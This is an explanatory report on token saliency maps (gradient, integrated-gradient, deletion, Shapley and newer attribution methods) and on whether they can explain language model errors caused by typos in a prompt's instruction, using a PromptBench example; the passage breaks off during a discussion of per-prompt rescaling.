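# Token saliency maps as explanations of language model errors caused by typos in a prompt

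## What is a saliency map, and what kind of error is it asked to explain?

A saliency map is a copy of a text in which colour marks how much each word, or fragment of a word, appears to affect a machine-learning model's output. Researchers use these maps to study individual predictions. If a model labels a film review as negative, the map may show a deep colour on "awful" and almost none on "the", and a reader will probably conclude that "awful" caused the negative label.

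In *PromptBench* (later retitled *PromptRobust*), Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used saliency maps to explain errors caused by typos. They had language models classify sentences, misspelled a few words in the task instructions, and found cases where the answer changed from correct to wrong. They then compared the maps of the clean and misspelled text and took the difference in colour as the reason for the error. Whether that difference can explain the error depends on what the model computes and on what exactly needs explaining.

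### Classifying a sentence with a prompt

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. These pieces are tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. The model replaces every token with its embedding, a long list of numbers, and all later computation works on those numbers and never on letters. At the far end come the logits, one number for each token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

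p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the logit of token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

To use a language model as a classifier, an experimenter writes a prompt with two parts: the instruction, which states the task, and the sample, which is the text to classify. *Ask Me Anything* (2022), a study of prompting, uses a typical layout in which an instruction to label snippets as positive or negative is followed by some solved examples, the snippet itself, and the word "Sentiment:". The model's next word is the label. The experimenter can compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", or let the model write a reply and look for either word in it. The choice affects what counts as an error, because a written reply may contain neither label, while a comparison always yields one of them.

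Suppose "negative" has a logit of 4 and "positive" a logit of 2. Softmax over those two words gives "negative" a probability of 0.88. The loss measures how badly a prediction misses the true label, and in classification it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to that label. Here the loss is 0.13 if the review is negative and 2.13 if it is positive.

The usual test material is SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. It derives from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. The treebank has 11,855 sentences with five grades of sentiment. Removing the neutral ones leaves 9,613 for the two-way task of labelling sentences positive or negative, including 872 for validation, according to *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains*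 (2019). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included SST-2 in *GLUE*, a widely used collection of language tests, and scored it by accuracy, the share of correct labels.

SST-2 sentences are short, 19 tokens on average, and much of the information about their sentiment is in single words. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, describes nine of the ten top features it found on SST-2 as lists of individual words. One negative feature is the presence of "awful", "horrible", "terrible" or a few similar words.

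### Seven typos in an instruction

This report uses one example from Zhu and colleagues repeatedly. The clean instruction opens with "Serving as a sentiment evaluation model" and continues with "determine if the given statement is 'positive' or 'negative'". The word "Classify:" comes before the sample, "i had to look away - this was god awful", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The misspelled prompt has the same sample and ending, but seven words of the instruction are different.

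| Clean word | Misspelled word | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | Servign | swap |
| sentiment | sentimBnt | replacement |
| evaluation | envaluation | insertion |
| determine | Qetermine | replacement |
| given | Iiven | replacement |
| statement | statemen | deletion |
| Classify | Classhfy | replacement |

These are character-level perturbations, small changes to the letters of a word that leave it readable to a person. A program called DeepWordBug generated them by altering words and testing how much each change harms the model's performance. Zhu and colleagues call any prompt with such changes an "adversarial prompt", whether the changes are accidental or deliberate. "Perturbed prompt" is more neutral.

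The model correctly answered "negative" when given the clean instruction. When given the misspelled one, it didn't switch to "positive" but gave no usable label; the paper quotes "None of the above choices" as a reply to a DeepWordBug prompt. The model may still have rated "negative" far more likely than "positive", and in that case an explanation of the choice between the two labels would not explain the error.

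The location of the typos also matters. Zhu and colleagues did not alter the samples or the label words, so the model still saw "awful" spelled correctly. If the sample had read "this was god awfvl", the typo would have damaged the evidence for the label, and the error would not be very puzzling. It is harder to explain why "Qetermine", which damages only the request for a label, would stop a model from giving the label that the sample plainly supports.

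A misspelled sample affects one classification, but an instruction precedes every sample in the test, so DeepWordBug searched for typos that produced a high loss summed over the whole dataset. It did not select "Qetermine" for its effect on this particular review, and some of the seven typos may not have affected the review at all.

Altering the samples can also affect accuracy by a different amount than altering the instructions. On SST-2, Zhu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 96.10% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with clean instructions and clean samples. Accuracy fell to 63.51% when they kept the instructions clean but used samples from AdvGLUE, a collection of sentences altered to mislead models. When they also added typos to the instructions, accuracy rose slightly to 66.22% with typos from the program DeepWordBug and fell to 58.78% with typos from another program, TextBugger.

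### Saliency scores and attention weights

A saliency map colours each token or word by its saliency score, a number for its apparent effect on a chosen output of the model, called the target. The target might be the loss on the true label or the logit of the label the model chose. Some methods calculate how steeply the target changes with a token's embedding, and others delete the word and run the model again. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) are careful to write that a token with a higher score "supposedly contributed" more to the output.

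In *AllenNLP Interpret*, Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) gave BERT, an earlier language model, a sentence with a blank for the person who rushed to the emergency room to see "her patient". BERT's first choice was "nurse", at 47.1%, and the saliency map highlighted "her" and "emergency". The researchers also used such tools on mistakes, and traced one sentiment model's wrong "positive" to the phrase "tony hawk style". They diagnosed that error from a single input, without comparing it to a second version of the text.

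Some papers call these scores "attention", which can cause confusion. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, an attention weight sets how much one position in the text draws on another at a given step. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, explain why this weight is a poor measure of a word's importance. It applies at only one point in the computation, when the representation at each position may already contain information from other words. Saliency methods typically cover the whole path from the embeddings to the output. Bastings and Filippova also cite experiments in which attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based scores.

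Zhu and colleagues name their two methods "Attention by Gradient" and "Attention by Deletion" and describe the model's attention as moving from one word to another, but neither method uses attention weights. Both produce saliency scores, with the loss on the true label as the target.

### Sensitivity, support and difference

A reader can bring at least three questions to a saliency map, and they are easy to run together.

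A saliency map can show which tokens would change the output most if they changed a little (sensitivity), or which tokens, as they stand, push the model towards the label it chose (support). Bastings and Filippova insist on this distinction, though they reserve the word "saliency" for support. A model can be highly sensitive to changes at a position where the current word contributes little. Some scores also lack a sign. As Yin and Neubig note, the length of a gradient does not show its direction, so a deep colour may mark a word that counts against the label.

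An error caused by typos raises the difference question of why the output changed between two prompts. A toy model with three inputs shows how much the answers to different questions about an output can differ. The score for "negative" is 5a + 2b + c, and the model outputs "negative" whenever the score exceeds 8. In the clean prompt, a = 0, b = 3 and c = 4, so the score is 10. A typo reduces c to 0, so the score falls to 6 and the model no longer outputs "negative".

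In both prompts, the score is most sensitive to a, and b gives the most support, with 6 points. But the failure is due entirely to c, which has the lowest sensitivity of the three and contributes nothing in the misspelled prompt. The two sensitivity maps are identical, so comparing them would not help. A real language model is not linear, and its sensitivities do change from prompt to prompt, but the largest change need not be at the word that caused the error.

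*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) separates "Why P rather than Q?", where Q did not happen, from "Why P but Q?", where both happened in different situations. Yin and Neubig build maps for "rather than" questions. In one example, the language model GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary maps usually put most weight on the word just before the prediction, here "from", which may explain why a verb in "-ing" follows but not why that verb is "barking". When they asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out. When the alternative was "walking", "stop" stood out. For a sentiment prompt, the matching question is why the model answered "negative" rather than "positive". This is a more specific version of the support question, and it still concerns one prompt. The typo case is a "but" question, because it asks why the model gave no label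 for one prompt but "negative" for another.

Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller holds that a good answer to a contrastive question has to cite a cause of one outcome that has no counterpart in the history of the other. Oxygen is among the causes of a barn fire, but it is also present in barns that do not burn, so people cite the dropped cigarette. In the running example, "awful" is like the oxygen. It appears in both prompts, so its presence cannot by itself explain the difference in outcome, however deeply a map colours it.

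If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the seven altered words together caused the error, because nothing else in the prompt changed. This conclusion doesn't require a saliency map. However, the changed reply doesn't show which of the seven words were responsible, alone or in combination, or how they led to the error inside the model. A claim that "Qetermine" in particular drew the model away from "awful" addresses both questions, so it needs further evidence.

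### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can be convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A saliency map is faithful if its scores match what the output depends on.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that colours random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible, which would improve their decisions, but the map would never accurately describe the model's reasoning. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

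Saliency maps of misspelled prompts are especially prone to this problem. The reader knows where the typos are and that the answer was wrong, so they find a deep colour on "Qetermine" convincing before anyone has tested whether that typo caused the error.

Faithfulness also can't be checked directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes it as an open validation problem in which researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input but not others. On that view, good results on correctly spelled reviews do not necessarily carry over to prompts with seven typos.

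## How is each token given a score?

Every saliency score comes from comparing the prompt with some other input. Gradient methods compare it with a version in which a token's embedding has moved a tiny distance, and removal methods compare it with a version that is missing a word. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) lists two further families, surrogate and decomposition methods. Surrogate methods also start by removing words, and decomposition methods work backwards through the network much as gradient methods do.

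### Gradients

Write e_i for the embedding of token i and F for the target. The gradient

g_i = ∂F/∂e_i

is a list of numbers as long as the embedding. Each number is the rate at which F changes as the matching number in e_i changes. After an ordinary run of the model, one backward pass through the same computation yields the gradients for every token in the prompt. If an embedding moves by a small amount δ, F changes by about g_i · δ, the sum of the products of matching entries.

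The gradient norm is the length of g_i as a vector:

‖g_i‖ = √(Σ_k g_ik²)

A small step along the gradient raises F more than a step of the same length in any other direction. The increase is about the step's length times the gradient norm. The norm is therefore a score of how sensitive F is to changes in the most effective direction, but there may be no real word in that direction.

The method came to text from image recognition. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace it to papers by Baehrens and colleagues in 2010 and Simonyan and colleagues in 2013. The second paper had "saliency maps" in its title and scored image pixels. By 2019 Wallace and colleagues offered a toolkit that used the same calculation to score tokens, under the name "vanilla gradient". They also included a variant, SmoothGrad, which repeatedly adds a little random noise to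 the embeddings and averages the gradients.

Zhu and colleagues use the gradient norm for their "Attention by Gradient" maps. They take F to be the loss on the true label, add up the gradients of each word's tokens, take the norm of the sum, and rescale the norms to run from 0 to 1 within each prompt.

A typo changes the input by more than a tiny step, though. When "determine" becomes "Qetermine", the model receives one or more different embeddings, which may be far from the original. The gradient at the original embedding can therefore be a poor guide to the model's output for the misspelled prompt.

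The gradient norm also ignores the embedding itself. To bring it in, multiply the two:

s_i = e_i · g_i

Input times gradient scores a token by the dot product of its embedding and its gradient. Suppose embeddings had only two entries and a token's gradient was (0.3, −0.4). The gradient norm would be 0.5 whatever the embedding. Input times gradient would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for the embedding (2, 1) and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 for (1, 2). The sign of this score indicates, to a first approximation, whether the token raises or lowers the target.

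Sundararajan and colleagues explain input times gradient by analogy with linear models, where practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by the value of its input. In the toy model 5a + 2b + c, the typo that reduced c from 4 to 0 left the gradient map unchanged, but input times gradient gives a, b and c scores of 0, 6 and 4 in the clean prompt and 0, 6 and 0 in the misspelled one. The maps differ only at c, by the amount the output fell. In a linear model, then, subtracting one map from the other locates the typo's effect, provided that the maps show signed contributions and not sensitivities.

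### Saturation and integrated gradients

Language models are not linear, and input times gradient fails where an output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and computes f(x) = min(x, 1). The output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient norm and input times gradient are both 0. Yet raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x is the only input that could have caused that change.

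A sentiment classifier's output probability also levels off. With two labels, the slope of the leading label's probability p with respect to the difference between the logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.98. This flattening shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor, so it can't change the tokens' ranking, but flattening inside the network can. For example, if one strongly negative word has already pushed an internal unit to its limit, the unit will barely respond to a second.

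Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the real input x. For entry k of the input, the score is

IG_k(x) = (x_k − x′_k) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_k dα

In the one-input example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole output.

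The scores for all entries always add up to F(x) − F(x′), which is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of the scores. If a token's entries sum to 0.3, the token accounts for 0.3 of the difference between the two outputs. A gradient norm of 0.3 has no comparable interpretation. Wallace and colleagues lose this advantage in their version for text because they reduce each token's entries to an L2 norm instead of adding them.

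In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, F(x) − F(x′), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking the total against this value and adding points if it falls short.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues want it to carry no signal, so that the scores describe only the input. They use a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings for text, although all-zero embeddings don't correspond to any text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so an embedding of zero is the natural way to represent a complete lack of importance.

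For an error caused by typos, it may be better to ignore that advice and use the clean prompt as the baseline and the misspelled prompt as the input. Then x_k − x′_k is zero for every unchanged token, so its score is zero too, and the scores of the changed tokens add up to the whole difference between the two outputs. This matches the difference question much better than two separate maps do. But it only works if both prompts have the same number of tokens, and the path between them still passes through embeddings that don't belong to any real word.

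Decomposition methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also avoid saturation. They pass the output back through the network layer by layer, using differences from a baseline instead of slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues object that these methods can score the same token differently in two networks with identical outputs for every input, because the scores depend on how each network arranges its calculations. Gradients and integrated gradients don't have this problem.

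### Removing words

The deletion score needs no calculus. For word i of a prompt x with true label y, Zhu and colleagues define it as

s_i = |L(x, y) − L(x without word i, y)|

where L is the loss. A prompt of 30 words takes 31 runs, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion.

DeepWordBug, the program that produced "Qetermine", uses a similar score. It deletes the words of the clean instruction one at a time, ranks them by how far accuracy falls, and then misspells them from the top of the ranking down. If a deletion map colours the misspelled words deeply, that may be partly because DeepWordBug selected them for the effect of deleting them.

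The deletion score and the gradient norm can disagree. Deleting a word is roughly like moving its embedding to zero, which by the approximation above changes the loss by about |e_i · g_i|. This is the absolute value of input times gradient, and it can be small even when the gradient norm is large. Zhu and colleagues report that their two methods gave similar results but don't quantify the similarity. For simplicity, they discuss only the gradient maps.

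Deletion also has side effects, because every later word moves up a place and what remains may not make sense. For example, removing "if" from the instruction to "determine if the given statement is 'positive' or 'negative'" makes it ungrammatical, and removing "negative" changes the task it describes. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Analysis of LLMs using Meaningful Counterfactuals*, warn that removing arbitrary words can leave incomplete and meaningless sentences. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a related worry that the score for an altered image may drop only because the network never saw anything like it in training.

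Masking replaces the word with a neutral token or an embedding of zeros, which keeps the text the same length, but the result is still unnatural. According to *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a method called ReAGent instead repeatedly replaces subsets of the input tokens with other tokens and updates their importance based on how much the model's next-token prediction changes. Cheng and colleagues remove or replace whole grammatical segments, and 97.2% of the sentences they generated were grammatically correct. But a score for a whole phrase is little help in judging one misspelled word inside it.

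Deletion measures the effect of "awful" compared with no word, while substitution measures its effect compared with the replacement word. The substitution score may be close to zero if the replacement is "terrible" and very large if it is "lovely".

### Words that duplicate each other

Removing one word at a time can miss evidence that the prompt contains twice. Suppose a review includes both "dull" and "awful", and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 with both words, 0.97 with either one alone, and 0.50 with neither. With probability as the target, each word has a deletion score of 0.01. A reader would conclude that neither word matters much, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.48.

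Shapley values correct for this by adding the words in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes on arrival:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ_orders [v(words before i, and i) − v(words before i)]

Here n is the number of words, and v is the target when only the listed words are present. Two words can be added in two orders. If "dull" is added first, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.97, a contribution of 0.47. If it is added second, it raises the probability from 0.97 to 0.98, a contribution of 0.01. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.24, and the value for "awful" is the same. The two values add up to 0.48, the total rise from 0.50 to 0.98.

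The idea comes from economics, where it was used to divide the cost of a shared project among the participants. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of the words, and a text of 30 words has 2³⁰ subsets, more than a billion. Researchers therefore sample some of the orders, although even one order takes about as many runs of the model as there are words. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that the odd combinations of present and absent inputs could distort the scores.

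LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a surrogate method: it fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one. A program creates many versions of the text with random words missing and records the target for each. It then fits a linear formula,

target ≈ b₀ + b₁ × (1 if word 1 is present) + b₂ × (1 if word 2 is present) + …

giving more weight to versions that are close to the original. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and so on are the scores.

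The coefficients depend heavily on the weights. If all four versions of the "dull" and "awful" example count equally, the best-fitting coefficient for each word is 0.24, the same as its Shapley value. If the weights are 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each version with one of the words, and 0.1 for the version with neither, the coefficient falls to 0.10. As the last weight approaches zero, the coefficient approaches 0.01, the deletion score. Saturation can therefore affect LIME too. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point, noting that nothing guarantees that the versions LIME examines will reach beyond the flat region. KernelSHAP, a later method that builds on LIME, sets the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

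Even Shapley values don't show that "dull" and "awful" duplicate each other. The values would be the same if the probability had been 0.74 with either word alone, in which case each word would have contributed 0.24 regardless of the other. Cheng and colleagues give the reverse case, where two symptoms are much more serious together than either is alone. A list with one number per word can't represent either relationship.

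Completeness also doesn't single out one correct method. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline and so determines the output by itself. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

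### Choosing the target

A change of target can reverse a map. For example, a model might reply "None" to a misspelled prompt whose true label is "negative". In a simplified, invented case, the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 5 for "None", 4 for "negative" and 2 for "positive". Deleting "awful" from the prompt leaves "None" at 5, lowers "negative" to 2 and raises "positive" to 3. Deleting "Qetermine" instead lowers "None" to 1 and doesn't change the other two logits. These numbers give the following changes.

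| Target | Change after deleting "awful" | Change after deleting "Qetermine" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the true label, "negative" | +1.82 | −1.18 |
| Logit of the true label, "negative" | −2 | 0 |
| Logit of the model's own answer, "None" | 0 | −4 |
| Logit of "negative" minus logit of "positive" | −3 | 0 |

The saliency map colours only "Qetermine" when the target is the logit of the model's own answer, but only "awful" when the target is the logit of "negative" or that logit minus the logit of "positive".

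Neither of those last two targets measures the error, which was that the model gave no label. The difference between the label logits can be used only to explain why one label scored higher than another, the kind of "rather than" question that Yin and Neubig ask.

The loss on the true label registers both words, because it depends on every word the model might write. If the loss covers the whole vocabulary, its gradient is

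∂L/∂e_i = Σ_v p_v × ∂(z_v − z_y)/∂e_i

where z_y is the logit of the true label, and p_v and z_v are the probability and logit of word v. Each rival counts in proportion to its probability. On a clean prompt the main rival to "negative" is probably "positive", while on the misspelled prompt it is "None". So even when two maps use the same loss, they can reflect competition between different pairs of words, and some of the difference in colour may come from that.

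Zhu and colleagues use the loss on the true label for both prompts. Wallace and colleagues use the loss on the model's own prediction, because they want to explain the answer the model gave. The two losses are the same when the model is right, so the choice matters only when it is wrong, which is when someone wants an explanation. In a reply of several tokens, such as "None of the above choices", each token has its own logit and could have its own map.

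*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient methods that can score a token's influence on a single logit, on the full set of next-token probabilities, or on the model's uncertainty.

Switching from probabilities to logits also reduces saturation but doesn't remove it. In the "dull" and "awful" example, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a logit difference of 3.89, and 0.97 to 3.48. Each word's deletion score rises from 0.01 to about 0.42, still far below the 3.89 that the two words contribute together.

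### What a norm or an absolute value discards

Zhu and colleagues take the absolute value of the change in loss, so +1.82 and −1.18 in the table above become 1.82 and 1.18, and both words count as important. But deleting "awful" makes the right answer less likely, while deleting "Qetermine" makes it more likely. The map therefore doesn't show which word supports "negative" and which one interferes with it.

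The gradient norm also can't show which label a word favours. When a model chooses between two labels, their probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The two gradients are therefore equal and opposite, and their norms are identical. As a result, the gradient-norm map for "positive" is the same as the map for "negative".

Input times gradient, LIME and Shapley values give each token a positive or negative score. Integrated gradients also do this if the program adds up the entries for each token, as do deletion scores if the program doesn't take the absolute value. A signed map of the misspelled prompt could at least show whether "Qetermine" counts for or against the right answer.

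### Access and cost

Scoring a token by its gradient requires access to the model's weights, while scoring it by removal requires only the model's outputs. If the removal score uses the loss, those outputs must include the probability of the true label.

| Method | Signed? | What it requires | Work for a 30-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | No | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
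| Input times gradient | Yes | Weights | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, if summed | Weights | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Deletion score | Only without the absolute value | Output probabilities | 31 runs |
| LIME | Yes | Output probabilities | One run for each sampled version |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Output probabilities | More than a billion runs |

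Many commercial models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, both of which Zhu and colleagues tested, are available only through an API, a service that accepts a prompt and returns a reply. Outsiders therefore can't compute gradient maps for them. If the service returns only text, experimenters can't compute a deletion score either and can see only whether the reply changed. Replies may also vary at random, so a different answer after a deletion could be a coincidence.

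*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) deals with both problems by comparing sets of replies. Its method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbours, which are tokens with similar embeddings, and collects many replies to each version of the prompt. A separate embedding model turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings end up close together. The method then calculates the energy distance between the two sets, which is twice the average distance between replies from different sets, minus the average distance within each set. The token's score is the average of this energy distance across several neighbours.

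For a model that always answers with one of two labels, the energy distance is 2d(p − q)², where p is the share of original replies that are "negative", q is the share of altered replies that are "negative", and d is the distance between the two labels. This score has no sign either, so a fall from 95% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 95% both score 0.245d.

The method also yields p-values, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. In one medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. A map would still colour those five most deeply, because some words always score highest. The p-values need some caution because Rauba and colleagues average them over neighbours, and an average of p-values doesn't have the usual error rate.

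Rauba and colleagues compared word rankings across seven models and found correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. They cite GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as a pair that agreed relatively well, with a correlation of 0.14. They take the disagreement as evidence that the models respond to different words, but noise in the scores would also lower the correlations. Their own tests show that results fluctuate when there are few replies. They also acknowledge that a token's nearest neighbour may not be very close to it. Scoring 30 words with five neighbours each and 20 replies per neighbour requires 3,000 replies, plus those for the original prompt.

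### Recent methods for decoder-only models

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they write one token at a time and base each on the prompt and everything written so far. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) argues that most attribution methods suit an older type of model and rely too heavily on linear approximations. Its method combines second derivatives (how quickly the slope changes), a measure of influence between tokens, and the information lost when a token is masked. Second derivatives alone would not solve the saturation problem, because the first and second derivatives of min(x, 1) are both zero at x = 2.

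Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, introduce a method called Grad-ELLM, which applies gradients inside the model's attention layers. In such a layer, the position that is about to produce the next token gathers information from every position i in the text. Each position supplies a list of numbers v_i, and the layer adds these up with weights λ_i:

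o = Σ_i λ_i v_i

Grad-ELLM calculates the gradient w of the next token's logit with respect to o. The score for position i in that layer is

H_i = max(0, λ_i (w · v_i))

The program then combines the scores from several layers and normalises them. Each score is essentially input times gradient, applied to what each position passes on instead of to its embedding. Attention weights are only one factor in the calculation. Huang and Chan replace the model's actual attention weights with a less sharply peaked version, because the originals tend to concentrate on very few tokens. The scores are therefore not an exact breakdown of what the layer computed.

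The maximum with zero is the most important part of the formula here because it discards all negative contributions. If "Qetermine" lowers the logit of "negative", its score for that target is zero, the same as for a word with no effect. "Qetermine" can get a positive score only if the target is a word it makes more likely, such as "None". Huang and Chan ran Grad-ELLM on SST-2 with open models from the Llama and Mistral families. Grad-ELLM can't run on a model available only through an API, because it needs access to both gradients and attention layers.

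Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, work from probabilities alone. They compare the probability of the model's whole response r given the prompt with its probability when one token is unknown:

A_i = log [ P(r | prompt) / P(r | prompt with token i unknown) ]

The denominator is a weighted average of the probability of r, calculated by putting every token in the vocabulary into position i in turn. Each token is weighted by the probability the model assigns it in that position, given the rest of the prompt.

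Suppose only three words could fill a gap in a review: "awful", "good" and "long", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. If the model answers "negative" with probability 0.98, 0.05 and 0.60 respectively, the average is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.401. If the prompt contains "awful", its score for the response "negative" is log(0.98/0.401), or about 0.89. If it contains "good", the score is log(0.05/0.401), or about −2.08. A negative score means the response would be more likely, on average, with something else in that position.

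This approach avoids the arbitrary baseline of integrated gradients, and it can handle a reply of several words because it scores the response as a whole. However, its scores depend on how the model divides words into tokens. Shilpika and colleagues noticed lower scores for "Sentence" and "Passage" in models that split those words in two. The method also has to run the model for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The eight models in the study had at most 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

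In one of their examples, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", followed by a question about the probe's launch date, and the model produced a muddled reply. The fragment "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's preferred alternative was "entence", the end of "Sentence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the reply became coherent. They got the same reply when they replaced only the fragment, which produced the non-word "Passentence".

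## How do scores become colours, and what do readers infer from them?

A gradient method produces a number for every entry of every token's embedding, but a saliency map shows one colour per word. A program must therefore reduce each token's numbers to a single score, merge the scores of any word that spans several tokens, rescale the results and turn them into colours. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which describes a toolkit for scoring the inputs of text-generating models, calls the merging "fundamental but often overlooked". Each of these steps can darken a word or blank it out without any change in the model's behaviour.

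### Merging numbers into word scores

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two common ways of reducing a token's numbers to a single score, the average and the L2 norm. For input times gradient, the average is the dot product divided by the number of entries, so it keeps the dot product's sign and its ranking of the tokens. Averaging a plain gradient makes less sense because positive and negative entries can cancel. The gradient (0.3, −0.4), for example, has an L2 norm of 0.5 but an average of −0.05.

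When a word spans several tokens, their values must also be merged to give the word one score. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "Explanation", which a tokenizer might split into "Expl" and "anation". Their software can add the two fragments' numbers entry by entry and then reduce the result to one score. Zhu and colleagues also add first and then take the norm. A program could instead take the norm of each fragment's gradient and then add the norms.

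A word's colour can depend on whether we add its fragments' gradients and then take the norm, or take each gradient's norm and then add the norms. Suppose a word has two fragments with gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The gradients add up to (0, 0), so the norm of their sum is 0. But each gradient has a norm of 3, so the sum of the norms is 6. The word could be blank on a map made the first way and the darkest word on a map made the second way.

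The norm of the summed gradients measures how sensitive the loss is to a shift that all the fragments share. If the embeddings of all the fragments moved by the same small amount δ, the loss would change by about (Σ g_i) · δ. There is no reason to expect a typo to cause such a shift. If the fragments can move independently, with a limit on their combined distance, the matching score is the square root of the sum of their squared gradient norms, which is 4.24 in this example.

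Splitting a word into fragments can raise its score. A word that is one token with gradient (1, 0) scores 1. If it is split into three fragments that each have that gradient, it scores 3, whether the program adds the gradients and then takes the norm or adds the three norms.

| Merging rule | One token, (1, 0) | Three fragments, each (1, 0) | Two fragments, (3, 0) and (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm of the summed gradients | 1 | 3 | 0 |
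| Sum of the norms | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Square root of the summed squares | 1 | 1.73 | 4.24 |
| Largest norm | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Typos often split words into more fragments. "Qetermine" could therefore get a deeper colour than "determine" just because it has more gradients to add up, or a fainter one because its gradients cancel. The map doesn't show which happened.

When a word's score is the largest of its fragment scores, splitting the word does not by itself raise its score. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses this rule when it compares explanations of BERT with words that people have marked. But under this rule, a word with two influential fragments scores no higher than a word with one. In a study of Turkish job titles, Sarti and colleagues used an even simpler rule, keeping only the first token's score.

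Adding the scores of a word's fragments is safer when the scores are contributions to an output. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds the fragments' SHAP values (estimated Shapley values), which keeps the total across the text unchanged. If two fragments contribute 0.1 and 0.2, the word contributes 0.3. *DePass* (2025), which also breaks an output into contributions, notes that scores can disperse across fragments and supports adding them. Gradient norms don't add up to a fixed total, so adding them can inflate a word's score.

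The choice of rule for merging token scores doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) found the same overall trend whether it added the scores or took the largest, but it was scoring whole solved examples in a prompt. The choice is more likely to matter when comparing "determine" with "Qetermine", because the two words may be split into different numbers of tokens.

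Another option is to score the whole word from the start, as Zhu and colleagues do in their deletion maps. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) supports this approach, although its evidence comes from audio. When the study merged fine-grained scores into word scores, its measure of agreement between scores never exceeded 0.6. Reliability was much higher when the study altered whole words.

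### Rescaling each prompt separately

Zhu and colleagues rescale the word scores of each prompt with a min-max formula:

s′ = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The lowest-scoring word gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The invented scores below show what can happen when a program applies the formula separately to a clean prompt and a misspelled one.

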